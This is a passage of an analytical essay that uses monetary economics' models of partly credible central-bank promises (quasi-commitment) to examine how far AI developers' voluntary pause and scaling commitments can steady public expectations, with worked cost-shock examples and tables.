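# Partly credible promises in monetary policy and AI safety: does quasi-commitment steady expectations?

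## Why promises about future policy matter, for central banks and AI developers

In monetary economics, quasi-commitment describes a central bank that announces a plan for the coming quarters and then, each quarter, sticks to it with a known probability between zero and one. The bank's credibility is how likely other people think it is to keep its promise. Economists use quasi-commitment to study the cases between the two textbook extremes, full credibility and none, and to ask how much a little credibility helps.

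The same question now applies to AI companies. Since 2023, several have promised to hold back a model or stop training if the model's abilities outpace the company's safeguards. These promises began as voluntary, with little outside enforcement. Anyone who relies on one has to judge how likely the company is to keep it, much as managers setting prices have to judge what the central bank will do next year.

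### A plan that stops being the best plan

Suppose a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, it does best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and army engineers then put up the defences. The government can announce in advance that it will never build a levee, but nobody has reason to believe it. This example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the paper that made the problem famous. Its other example is patents. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but an inventor who expects this may not bother to invent.

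Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that was best when the policymaker announced it stops being best once others have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott traced the problem to one effect that the policymaker leaves out. People anticipate future policy, so it affects what they decide today. When the time comes to set that policy, those decisions have already been made, and a policymaker who simply picks the best option available will ignore the effect policy had on them. If people didn't look ahead, there would be no such effect and no time inconsistency.

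*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Nobel Prize's background paper on the two economists' award, points out that the difficulty arises even when a government wants exactly what its citizens want. Kydland and Prescott themselves wrote that the case for rules is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil".

Their monetary example concerned a bank that is tempted to lower unemployment with a burst of surprise inflation. The public expects this, so the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment. Later work on quasi-commitment mostly leaves out that temptation. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003), which introduced the term, assumes a bank that is content with the economy's normal level of output and wants only to stabilize the economy after a shock. Even this bank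 makes promises that it will later want to drop.

### A cost shock, worked through

Three quantities matter in their example. Inflation expectations are how fast firms and households expect prices to rise. The output gap is what the economy produces minus what it would produce if prices adjusted freely, and a negative gap means a slump. A cost-push shock raises prices for a reason other than strong demand, such as a jump in the price of oil.

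The new Keynesian Phillips curve ties the three together. Firms cannot change their prices all the time, so a firm that sets a price today wants it to be about right for some while. It therefore looks at current demand, at current costs and at the inflation it expects. In symbols:

π_t = κx_t + βE_tπ_{t+1} + u_t

Here π_t is inflation in quarter t, x_t is the output gap and u_t is the cost-push shock. E_tπ_{t+1} is the inflation that people in quarter t expect for the next quarter. κ measures how strongly demand moves prices, and β, just below one, is the weight on the future. Schaumburg and Tambalotti set κ at 0.1 and β at 0.99. With values like these, lowering expected inflation reduces inflation much more than a slump does. Cutting output by one percentage point lowers inflation by only a tenth of a point, while cutting expected inflation by one point lowers it by nearly a full point.

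Suppose a shock would, by itself, add one percentage point to annual inflation for a single quarter. The bank wants inflation at its target of zero and output at its normal level. It scores each quarter by adding the square of inflation to 0.048 times the square of the output gap, so a lower score is better. The table uses Schaumburg and Tambalotti's formulas and parameter values to compare the bank's response when it cannot make promises with its response when everyone knows it will do what it says.

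| Quarter | Inflation, no promises | Output gap, no promises | Inflation, certain promise | Output gap, certain promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.83 | −1.72 | 0.64 | −1.33 |
| One later | 0 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.85 |
| Two later | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.54 |
| Three later | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.35 |

The bank without promises causes a sharp but short slump. The bank that makes promises announces a milder squeeze that continues after the shock has ended. Firms then expect prices to fall slightly, so they raise their own prices less right away, and the bank gets lower inflation with a smaller initial slump. The total loss, with later quarters slightly discounted, is 0.83 for the first bank and 0.64 for the second.

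One quarter later, the shock is over. Firms have already held their prices down, and nothing the bank does now can undo that. All that remains of the plan is a slump with falling prices, which the bank could end immediately by returning the output gap and inflation to zero. If firms had believed the promise and the bank then broke it, the total loss would have been only 0.49. The bank is therefore tempted to break its promise, and firms can work this out too. Unless something holds the bank to its word, they will not believe the promise, and the loss will be 0.83 again.

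Economists have names for the possible arrangements. Under full commitment the policymaker announces a plan and everyone knows that it will follow the plan with certainty. Under discretion it chooses afresh each period and no promise binds. Quasi-commitment covers the ground in between. The policymaker keeps the plan each quarter with a probability q, the keeping probability, and otherwise re-optimises, which means that it drops the old plan and announces whichever one looks best from today. Setting q to 1 gives full commitment and setting it to 0 gives discretion. (Schaumburg and Tambalotti work with the chance of a broken promise, α, which is 1 minus q.)

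Quasi-commitment, the middle ground between full commitment and discretion, is arguably more realistic than either. *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, by Debortoli, Maih and Nunes, calls it "loose commitment" and observes that governments have defaulted on past promises, which full commitment rules out. Yet discretion cannot describe a government that makes a promise, keeps it despite temptation and benefits.

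### If-then commitments

An AI developer's version of such a plan usually takes the form of an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a named capability, then named safeguards, or a pause, will follow. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, worked through a case in detail. (Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea and disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

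Karnofsky's trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that could coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance more than 10 percent. If a model can do that, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky noted that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

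The idea became public within a week in September 2023. On the 19th, the AI company Anthropic issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose spirit Anthropic (2023) credited to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

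In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) said that a good policy should name the dangerous capabilities at which a developer would stop, the protections it needs, the tests that give early warning and the response if protections lag behind. The policy should also let outsiders check compliance and keep the developer from changing it in a rushed or opaque way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar documents, though not equally firm ones. Karnofsky observed that Google DeepMind's first version did not specify which safeguards went with which capability and left the company to decide case by case. Even if such a promise is sincere, outsiders can form only a vague expectation from it.

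On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and others joined by February 2025. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out their risk thresholds and what they will do on reaching them. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) includes a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. It also allows companies to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

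These documents were meant to shape what other people expected of developers. Anthropic wrote in the first RSP that it wanted to establish "clear expectations and accountability". METR hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of a developer's likelihood of noticing when further scaling is too dangerous, and of reacting properly. By using the word "likelihood", METR was describing something closer to a high probability that the developer would keep its promise than to a guarantee.

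The hoped-for effects also depended on people acting before any threshold was reached. When it replaced the pause commitment, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching new models, competitors to adopt similar policies, and governments eventually to turn such policies into law. Karnofsky mentioned an early sign of the effect on staff. Anthropic had said that its security and safety teams needed to hire heavily to have the next level's safeguards ready in time.

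So far, the resemblance to the cost shock is fairly close. The promise has some of its effect early, because others believe it and act on it. The developer has to keep it later, when a capable model is ready but the safeguards are not. By then the hiring has happened and rivals have published their own frameworks, so the remaining benefits of a pause may look small beside what the developer would lose. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would probably not hold companies back in the long run once there was a lot of money to be made. The monetary case differs here, because the bank in the example wants what the public wants and is still tempted to break its promise, whereas a developer has commercial reasons of its own to carry on.

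### What it would mean for expectations to be stable

The claim that credible promises stabilise expectations can mean at least three things: that forecasts vary little from one quarter to the next, that they return to a target after a shock, or that they match what happens.

These meanings give different results even in the example above. Under discretion, firms expect zero inflation next quarter whether or not there is a shock, so their one-quarter-ahead forecasts do not vary. Under full commitment, the forecast moves to −0.23 when the shock hits and takes several quarters to return. By the first meaning, expectations are steadier when nobody believes the bank, although inflation jumps higher. This depends on the shock lasting only one quarter. If costs stay high for a while, expected inflation stays high under discretion too. A forecast can also stay steady because people have stopped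 expecting anything from the policymaker.

It is even harder for expectations to match what happens under quasi-commitment. Firms that know q will expect an average of two outcomes, one where the bank keeps to its plan and one where it drops it. They are right on average, but in the quarter after the shock they are wrong whatever the bank does. Schaumburg and Tambalotti remark that the public is surprised when a promise is kept as well as when it is broken. Saying that the public is not systematically surprised is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it is not surprised.

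With an AI developer, the forecast is a judgement about whether the company will really stop if a model crosses the threshold. That judgement might stay much the same from month to month, recover after alarming news, or turn out to be correct. Whether it is correct is hard to check, because a given developer may face an expensive pause only once, whereas economies suffer shocks all the time. One event is little evidence of whether 70 percent was the right estimate.

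Anyone asking whether quasi-commitment steadies expectations therefore needs to specify the sense they mean each time. The question also combines two others that are easy to confuse. The first is whether partial credibility is better than none, so that a promise with a fair chance of failing still does some good. The second is whether partial credibility is ever better than full commitment. Answering yes to the first does not support answering yes to the second.

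The reason a promise is less than certain also matters. In the monetary model, the bank drops its plan at random, with odds that don't depend on how hard the plan has become to keep. A developer might instead include an escape clause, which states when it may set the promise aside. Karnofsky suggested one for the case where a rival that ignores such commitments is about to pull ahead. Or the developer might promise without reservation, then revise the promise when it becomes hard to keep. An observer could put the chance of a pause at 70 percent in all three cases but would not have the same reasons to act on that estimate, because a promise that is dropped when it becomes hard to keep is missing just when others most need it.

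In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, no bank can do better than a fully committed one. But that bank has a contingent plan, which states in advance what it will do in every circumstance, so it never faces a situation that its promise fits badly. Real promises are cruder. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations".

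## How quasi-commitment works and how much it gains

In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, the central bank writes the same kind of contingent plan that a fully committed bank would write, and the only difference is that the plan is not certain to last. Central bankers are replaced from time to time, and each can guarantee her own promises but cannot bind her successor.

### A draw at the start of each quarter

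Each quarter begins with a random draw whose result everyone can see. With probability q, the current policymaker stays and follows her plan; otherwise, a new policymaker takes over and re-optimises. Everyone also sees the quarter's cost shock. Firms then set their prices, which requires forecasting next quarter's inflation before they know the result of the next draw.

The newcomer has the same goals as her predecessor, but she drops the old plan because it has already shaped expectations. She knows her successor will drop her plan for the same reason.

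Since firms know q, they weight the two outcomes by their odds:

E_tπ_{t+1} = q × (inflation if the plan continues) + (1 − q) × (inflation if a new plan replaces it)

If the shock lasts only one quarter, the second outcome is zero, because a newcomer who arrives after it has passed has nothing to correct and goes straight to zero inflation and normal output. A promise of falling prices therefore lowers expected inflation by q times the promised fall. If costs stay high for a while, the second outcome is above zero, because the newcomer would still have to deal with the rest of the shock.

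The odds of a broken promise are the same every quarter, whatever state the economy is in. This keeps the mathematics manageable, because if the public's doubts could make a broken promise more likely, firms would have to forecast the effect of their own forecasts. Schaumburg and Tambalotti accept that their model assumes credibility and does not explain it. They compare this to the common assumption in economics that each firm can change its price only at random dates, which is unrealistic but useful for studying the effects of sticky prices.

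Debortoli and colleagues suggest a few ways a real promise might fail at random. The dominant view on a central bank's committee can shift as its members change. At the Federal Reserve, for instance, the presidents of the regional banks other than New York take turns voting for a year at a time. Pressure from politicians and the financial industry also comes and goes. Or the bank may keep its promise only because the public would punish it for breaking it, and the public may sometimes fail to organise the punishment. In each case the timing could be unrelated to the state of the economy, although they leave open whether it is.

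The basic set-up predates the term "quasi-commitment". In *Models of Policy under Stochastic Replanning* (1986, published in a journal in 1987), Roberds studied a series of administrations that replace one another at random. Schaumburg and Tambalotti describe their own mathematics as very similar. They proved that a standard solution method works for such problems, which Roberds had only assumed, and extended it to a wider range of models. They considered their most important addition to be interpreting the frequency of turnover as a measure of how credible the policy is.

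### The same shock with a promise that may fail

Take the same one-quarter cost shock and parameter values as before, and write λ for the weight of 0.048 on output. For as long as a plan lasts, the best policy obeys a simple rule:

π_t = −(λ/κ)(x_t − x_{t−1})

For each percentage point by which the output gap falls in a quarter, the bank accepts 0.48 points of inflation. When the gap is closing again, it aims for falling prices. In the first quarter of a plan, the bank counts the previous gap as zero. The probability q does not appear in the rule because its two effects cancel out. A promised slump helps today only in proportion to q, but the bank will also have to go through with it only with probability q.

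The keeping probability matters through the Phillips curve, where promised inflation now has a weight of qβ instead of β. Combining the curve with the rule shows how the slump fades. Each quarter that the plan survives, a fraction μ of the previous quarter's output gap remains, where μ is the smaller solution of

qβμ² − (qβ + κ²/λ + 1)μ + 1 = 0

Economists call this the stable root because the larger solution would make the slump grow without limit. It is about 0.64 when q is 1 and about 0.68 when q is 5/6. A plan lasts 1/(1 − q) quarters on average, so one with a keeping probability of 5/6 lasts six. The initial slump also depends on μ and equals μκ/λ, or about 2.08 times μ.

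| Quarter | Inflation, q = 1 | Output gap, q = 1 | Inflation, q = 5/6, plan kept | Output gap, q = 5/6, plan kept | Chance that the 5/6 plan is still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.64 | −1.33 | 0.68 | −1.41 | 100% |
| One later | −0.23 | −0.85 | −0.22 | −0.96 | 83% |
| Two later | −0.15 | −0.54 | −0.15 | −0.65 | 69% |
| Three later | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.44 | 58% |

The paths under full commitment and under a 5/6 probability of keeping promises are close. In the quarter of the shock, the fully committed bank lowers inflation by 0.36 points, 0.13 through the slump and 0.23 through lower expected inflation. The bank with a 5/6 probability of keeping its promises gets only 0.18 from expectations, so it causes a slightly deeper slump and still ends up with slightly more inflation. A bank that cannot make promises gets nothing from expectations and relies entirely on a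 slump of 1.72.

Less credibility makes the planned slump last longer, but the actual slump is shorter on average because newcomers often cut it short. Averaged over all possible draws, the output gap one quarter after the shock is −0.80 when q is 5/6, compared with −0.85 under full commitment. Two quarters after the shock, it is −0.45, compared with −0.54.

A bank does worse when it keeps a promise that few people believed. Suppose q is one half, so that plans last two quarters on average, but by luck this plan is never dropped. The output gap starts at −1.56 and is still −0.88 two quarters later. The total loss is 0.91, more than the 0.83 that a bank unable to make promises would suffer, because the economy goes through the whole promised slump while firms give the promise only half weight. The policy is still worth adopting beforehand because its expected loss is 0.75, counting the cases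 where a newcomer ends the slump early.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti saw this as a crude picture of Paul Volcker's time as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Volcker inherited a bank with little credibility on inflation and put the American economy through a painful recession, apparently to gain more credibility. Their model cannot fully represent that choice, because its policymakers always re-optimise when they get the chance and its public never revises q. Policymakers therefore cannot build a reputation by keeping a difficult promise, a limitation Schaumburg and Tambalotti left for later research.

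### When breaking the promise pays most

The same equations give a measure of the bank's temptation to break its promise. Economists assign each constraint in a problem a number, called a multiplier, that measures how much relaxing the constraint slightly would help. Here the constraint is that policy must match what firms earlier expected. Its multiplier is proportional to the current output gap, so the deeper the recession the bank has promised, the more it would gain from dropping the promise.

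Once the cost shock has passed, carrying out the rest of the plan only adds to the bank's loss, which rises with the square of the slump. A shock twice as large calls for a slump twice as deep, so the bank gains four times as much by breaking its promise. Under full commitment, dropping the plan one quarter after the shock would reduce the loss by 0.15. The reduction would be 0.06 a quarter later and only 0.02 a quarter after that, so most of the temptation passes within the first quarter or two.

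That timing depends on how small the model is. Debortoli and colleagues used a much larger model of the American economy to study a shock that pushes up wages. In their model, a bank with a keeping probability of 0.9 promises a recession that builds up slowly, and the gain from breaking the promise peaks after about nine quarters. By then inflation is already below target and output is at its lowest, so the bank has to keep its promise when doing so looks least useful.

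In both models the odds take no account of any of this. The policymaker is as likely to drop the plan in a mild slump as in a deep one. Schaumburg and Tambalotti suggested letting the chance of a broken promise rise with the multiplier, which would be more realistic, but they would then have lost the simple structure that lets them solve the model. (They could more easily have tied the draws to unusually large shocks, a case with its own literature on escape clauses.)

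### How much partial credibility gains

Schaumburg and Tambalotti measure the value of credibility by calculating how much of the gap in expected loss between discretion and full commitment a given keeping probability closes. Their main result is that most of the gain comes at "relatively low levels of credibility". A plan that lasts six quarters on average achieves 75 percent of the gain, and one that lasts three and a half years achieves 90 percent.

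Those results use a very small weight on output, derived from household preferences in the model. Central bankers and many economists would give output more weight. When output counts as much as inflation, securing half the gain takes a lifetime of two years, and securing 75 percent takes nineteen quarters. The table gives the shares Schaumburg and Tambalotti report for particular lifetimes and the chance that a promise survives under each.

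| Weight on output | Average life of a plan | Chance of surviving a quarter (q) | Chance of surviving a year | Share of the gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 quarters | 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 3 quarters | 67% | 20% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 6 quarters | 83% | 48% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 14 quarters | 93% | 74% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 quarters | 75% | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 8 quarters | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| 1 | 19 quarters | 95% | 81% | 76% |
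| 1 | 50 quarters | 98% | 92% | 90% |

Any claim about how much credibility is enough needs a stated period, because the same q can seem high over a quarter and low over a year. A plan that lasts six quarters on average has an 83 percent chance of surviving each quarter and about a 48 percent chance of surviving a whole year. "Low credibility" is an odd name for the quarterly figure, since few people would call a colleague unreliable for keeping her word five times out of six. But if an AI company promised to pause and everyone gave the promise even odds of surviving the year, they might well call it weak.

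The choice of measure also affects how much a little commitment appears to gain. Lengthening a plan's average life from one quarter to two raises q from zero to 50 percent, while lengthening it from fourteen quarters to fifteen raises q by only about half a percentage point. This is why the first few quarters of average life bring most of the gain. When the gain is plotted against q instead, each increase in q adds somewhat more than the one before. With the small weight on output, Schaumburg and Tambalotti's formulas give about 18 percent of the gain when q is 25 percent, 41 percent when q is 50 percent and 68 percent when q is 75 percent.

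With equal weights, the curve bends much more. A q of one half secures only about 11 percent of the gain, and three quarters secures about 30 percent. Under full commitment, a bank that cares this much about output chooses a very mild slump that takes about seven quarters to shrink by half, compared with a quarter and a half for the bank that cares mostly about inflation. More of the promise then concerns the distant future, and a promise with a good chance of failing each quarter is unlikely to last that long. Full commitment also gains less with equal weights, cutting the loss by about 8 percent, compared with 23 percent for the bank that cares mostly about inflation.

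Partial credibility helps in this model at every level and under every weight that Schaumburg and Tambalotti tried. Whether a modest amount brings most of the benefit depends on how far ahead the promise has to extend.

### Why some randomness does not beat full commitment

Even if a promise that might fail is better than none, it is no better than a certain one in Schaumburg and Tambalotti's framework, where full commitment to the best contingent plan gives the lowest expected loss. Fischer (1980), in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, had conjectured that "a randomized policy that is rationally expected may do better" than the best plan fixed in advance. Schaumburg and Tambalotti note that this could be read as an early hint of quasi-commitment, but that it does not hold in their framework.

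A bank can gain by breaking a promise that firms fully believe. In the earlier example, doing so reduced the loss to 0.49, against 0.64 for keeping the promise. But firms that know how likely the bank is to drop its plan do not fully believe the promise, so the more often the bank drops the plan, the less the promise lowers inflation in the first place.

In the cost-shock example, the expected loss is 0.68 when q is 5/6. Suppose instead that a fully committed bank promises to follow the average path from those random draws with certainty. The output gap is then −1.41, −0.80, −0.45, and so on, with inflation averaged in the same way. Firms expect the same inflation next quarter as before, so inflation in the quarter of the shock is also the same. But the bank's loss falls to 0.65, because the loss squares deviations in each quarter, which makes swinging between a deep slump and none worse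 than a steady slump of average depth. The best plan without randomness lowers the loss further, to 0.64.

The argument works for any q, provided that in the model averaging leaves the Phillips curve satisfied and the bank dislikes variation. It compares the random promise with a plan that is certain to be followed and already covers every circumstance. It doesn't apply to a rigid promise that ignores some circumstances, which a bank may well gain from being able to abandon.

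Debortoli and colleagues report a more general result from two of them, Debortoli and Nunes, who proved that welfare rises with the probability of keeping the plan. The proof does not show how steeply it rises.

### A larger model gives a less generous answer

Schaumburg and Tambalotti called their study preliminary and left open whether its result would hold in other models. Their model has only one kind of shock that matters and a single equation for inflation. Debortoli and colleagues tested the question in the Smets-Wouters model, a standard description of the American economy in which both wages and prices are sticky. Consumers adjust their habits slowly, firms find it costly to change their investment quickly, and six kinds of shock disturb the economy. The central bank tries to limit inflation, output gaps and abrupt changes in interest rates.

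As in the small model, more credibility is always better, but an earlier draft by Debortoli and colleagues finds that the gains come only at high levels of commitment. A bank with little credibility therefore benefits little from a small increase. A bank with a strong reputation should be especially careful, because losing even a little credibility does considerable harm. Losing all of it would be as bad, by the bank's own measure, as having inflation permanently off target by about 0.47 percentage points.

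Debortoli and colleagues present this as a contrast with Schaumburg and Tambalotti, but it is partly a difference of degree. Both curves bend the same way when the gain is plotted against the keeping probability, and Debortoli and colleagues point out that the shape changes with the measure. The bend does matter in the larger model, though, and the slow recession described above suggests one likely reason. If the hardest part of the promise comes nine quarters after the shock, a plan with a q of 0.9 has a 39 percent chance of lasting that long. With a q of 0.5, the chance is about 0.2 percent, and firms have little reason to let such a promise affect their prices.

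Small departures from full commitment also change how the economy behaves. In the larger model, demand shocks cause about 55 percent of the movement in interest rates under full commitment, but about 17 percent at a q of 0.9, the value that brought the model closest to American data. The partly credible bank's interest rate peaks about ten quarters after the wage shock, when the rate would barely respond under either full commitment or discretion, so the bank's behavior isn't simply an average of the two.

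*Loose Commitment*, by Debortoli and Nunes, studied a government that wants to promise low taxes on capital to encourage investment, but is later tempted to tax the capital people have built up. A 75 percent chance of keeping the plan each year secured only 13 percent of the gain from full commitment. Debortoli and Nunes thought monetary policy might be different, and tested two other explanations. Running Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model with years instead of quarters did not change the pattern, and adding some inertia to inflation narrowed the difference only slightly. Later results from the Smets-Wouters model make a clean split between monetary and fiscal policy less convincing, because the gains there also come mainly at high levels of commitment.

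Debortoli and Nunes probably also overstated the contrast. They cite the 2007 journal version of Schaumburg and Tambalotti's paper for the result that a 75 percent chance of keeping a promise each quarter brings about 90 percent of the gains. The 2003 figures do not match this result. At 75 percent, a promise lasts four quarters on average, and in the 2003 table an average of three quarters brings 57 percent of the gains, six brings 78 percent, and fourteen are needed to reach 90 percent.

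A promise can also be partial because it is completely firm but only for a fixed time. In Clymo and Lanteri's *Fiscal Policy with Limited-Time Commitment* (2019), each government sets policy for the next few years, and its successors must follow it. In the main example, having no commitment lowers households' welfare by the equivalent of 9.3 percent of their consumption, compared with full commitment. One year of commitment recovers over a third of that loss, and three years recover two thirds. The first year helps most because next year's tax matters more to someone investing today than later taxes do. In some simpler economies, such as one where the government must balance its budget every year, one year of commitment does as well as full commitment.

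These gains come with a much shorter commitment than those Debortoli and Nunes found, since a promise with a 75 percent chance of surviving each year lasts four years on average. The two models differ in other ways, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the form of the promise. But a firm one-year promise is useful to investors because they know next year's policy, whereas the 75 percent promise has a one in four chance of being gone by the time their first returns come in.

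## Is some credibility necessary for stable expectations?

In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, outcomes worsen continuously as a central bank's credibility falls to zero. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy*, argue that they change abruptly at zero. In their account, any chance that the bank will keep its promise, even one in ten million, is enough to anchor expectations and bring inflation back to target. If everyone knows that the bank will re-optimise every quarter, inflation spirals up or down. A minimum of credibility would then be a "necessary condition" for stable inflation, and a bank with none would gain enormously from a token amount.

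The argument fails in its own model, mainly because the solution drops a term from the inflation equation. Some other models give a reason to think credibility is necessary, but they require much more than a token amount.

### From a one-quarter horizon to a spiral

Chatelain and Ralf use the same Phillips curve as before, with parameter values from Jordi Galí's textbook. The weight on the future, β, is 0.99, and the effect of demand on prices, κ, is 0.1275. The parameter ε, which measures how readily customers switch between firms' products, is 6. The weight on output relative to inflation in household welfare is then κ/ε, or about 0.02. Cost shocks fade slowly, with 80 percent of a shock carrying over from each quarter to the next (ρ = 0.8).

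The argument begins with what a policymaker cares about when q is zero. She is certain to be gone next quarter, so she minimises this quarter's loss alone and takes expected inflation as given. Her best choice is x_t = −επ_t, a slump of six points for every point of inflation. Chatelain and Ralf put this rule into the Phillips curve and solve for next quarter's expected inflation:

E_tπ_{t+1} = ((1 + κε)/β)π_t − (1/β)u_t

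The equation multiplies π_t by 1.78, and economists call such a multiplier a root. If the equation describes where inflation goes next, any departure from the right path grows by 78 percent a quarter.

A policymaker who might stay has a reason to care about later quarters, so her plan has the stable root μ described earlier, with κε replacing κ²/λ in the formula. This root rises only from 0.43 at full commitment to 0.57 when q is one in ten million. At q = 0, Chatelain and Ralf's root jumps to 1.78, a sudden change they call a bifurcation. In the quarter of a one-point shock, they find inflation of 0.65 under full commitment, 0.57 with almost no credibility and 1.03 with none. The loss is 89 percent higher under discretion than under full commitment.

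They explain this by the direction in which the bank pushes output. For a given rate of inflation today, the Phillips curve links higher output today to lower expected inflation next quarter. They argue that a bank that wants to bring inflation down next quarter should therefore let output rise with inflation. When they write the policy as a response to current inflation and the current shock, the coefficient on inflation is positive at every q above zero, and about 7.8 when q is tiny. Under discretion it is −6, which they interpret as pushing output the wrong way.

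Textbook accounts of discretion contain no spiral. Chatelain and Ralf say that the textbooks get this result by adding four unstated assumptions to the premise that the bank re-optimises every quarter:

- Firms' forecasts of inflation do not depend on current or past inflation.
- Firms never settle on a path that spirals.
- Output can jump freely, with no starting value inherited from the past.
- The bank and the firms know every variable and parameter with infinite precision.

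They compare this to "building epicycles on epicycles". Under all four assumptions, inflation stays at 1.03 times the remaining cost shock. They find the last assumption impossible to believe, and conclude that in practice a discretionary bank would end up in a spiral with probability one.

### Why a root above one need not mean a spiral

To read 1.78 as a growth rate is to treat today's inflation as inherited and next quarter's as the result. But firms in this model set today's prices by looking ahead. Turned around to match, the same equation is

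π_t = 0.56E_tπ_{t+1} + 0.57u_t

where 0.56 is one divided by 1.78. A one-point change in the inflation that firms expect ten quarters from now moves inflation today by about 0.003 points. The high root means that distant worries hardly matter.

For this reason economists usually want the root to be above one. Blanchard and Kahn (1980) showed that a model of this kind has exactly one non-explosive path if it has as many roots above one as variables that are free to jump. Only inflation is free to jump here, so the model needs exactly one such root. If the root were below one, many paths would lead back to the target, and firms could not tell which one the others were on.

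On the standard reading, discretion is stable but leads to large losses. After a one-point shock, inflation is 1.03, then 0.82, 0.66 and 0.53, so it takes about three quarters to halve. In the earlier example with a one-quarter shock, the root under discretion was 1.22, also above one, and inflation returned to zero a quarter later.

The change of sign is also less significant than it looks. In the first quarter of any plan, Chatelain and Ralf's equations give a slump of six points per point of inflation, the same as under discretion. Their coefficient is positive because the rule also responds separately, and negatively, to the cost shock. When q is tiny, the rule is roughly x_t = 7.84(π_t − u_t), which is the Phillips curve rearranged with expected inflation set to zero.

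The paper has a point about the spirals. Nothing in these equations stops firms from all expecting runaway inflation, so economists have to rule that out by assumption. But the problem exists at every level of credibility. The paper's appendix derives a second root for every positive q, equal to 1/(βqμ), which the solution discards. That root is 2.4 under full commitment, 4.1 when q is one half and about 18 million when q is one in ten million. Multiplied by q, it approaches 1.78 as q falls to zero. The 1.78 under discretion therefore corresponds to the discarded root, while the 0.57 it is compared with comes from the root the solution keeps.

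They could reply that under commitment the bank itself discards the explosive root, because an explosive plan is never optimal. The mathematics does work that way, but firms still have to expect the inflation that the bank has planned. It is hard to see why firms would coordinate on an announcement with a one-in-ten-million chance of surviving the quarter, yet fail to find the only path that does not explode.

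There is also some economic reason to rule out runaway inflation. *Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025) uses the full equations of a new Keynesian economy instead of the usual linear approximation. Firms in the model can change prices only at random dates, and each knows that it might never get another chance. If long-run inflation were above a certain rate, a firm could not put a finite value on its future profits, so no equilibrium has long-run inflation that high. With the paper's parameter values, the ceiling is about 28 percent a year. This ceiling is partly an artefact of the pricing assumption, since real firms change prices more often when inflation is high, and real countries have had far worse inflation.

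### An error of 10 percent

To show how fragile discretion is, Chatelain and Ralf simulate inflation starting 10 percent above or below its correct value. With q at one in ten million, the error shrinks to less than 1 percent after eight quarters, but under discretion it grows to 110 percent after four.

This follows directly from the two roots, and it isn't much like a measurement error. Under discretion, inflation starts 10 percent too high only if firms already expect it to be too high by about 18 percent of the starting level next quarter, 32 percent the quarter after that, and so on. The spiral in the experiment therefore results from assuming that everyone forecasts one.

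An ordinary mistake has a different effect. Suppose firms overestimate by 10 percent how strongly inflation responds to cost shocks. Their forecast for next quarter is then 10 percent too high, but with the same parameter values actual inflation is only about 4.5 percent too high. If they revise their estimate to match what they saw, the next error is 2 percent and the one after that 0.9 percent. Or suppose the bank misjudges the economy and causes a slump of 5.4 points, instead of 6, for each point of inflation. First-quarter inflation is then 1.12 instead of 1.03, but it still fades by 20 percent a quarter.

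These calculations show that discretion can survive without perfect knowledge, though they don't prove that real firms learn this way. *Expectations Traps and Coordination Failures with Discretionary Policymaking* also considers learning, using it to test which equilibria deserve attention when a model has several.

Chatelain and Ralf's worry is more serious if inflation depends heavily on its own past, because a root above one can then mean that inflation actually explodes. In a broader history of the subject, *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020), they describe how the strength of the bank's response determines whether inflation carried over from the past dies out. They credit Volcker's "discretionary monetary policy" of 1979 to 1982 with turning a rising trend into inflation that returned to its average. They use "discretionary" in an older sense, for a bank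 that responds to events. The data do not settle which kind of Phillips curve is right. Chatelain and Ralf report that only about half of a large set of American estimates have the sign that their forward-looking curve requires.

### The inflation a successor would choose

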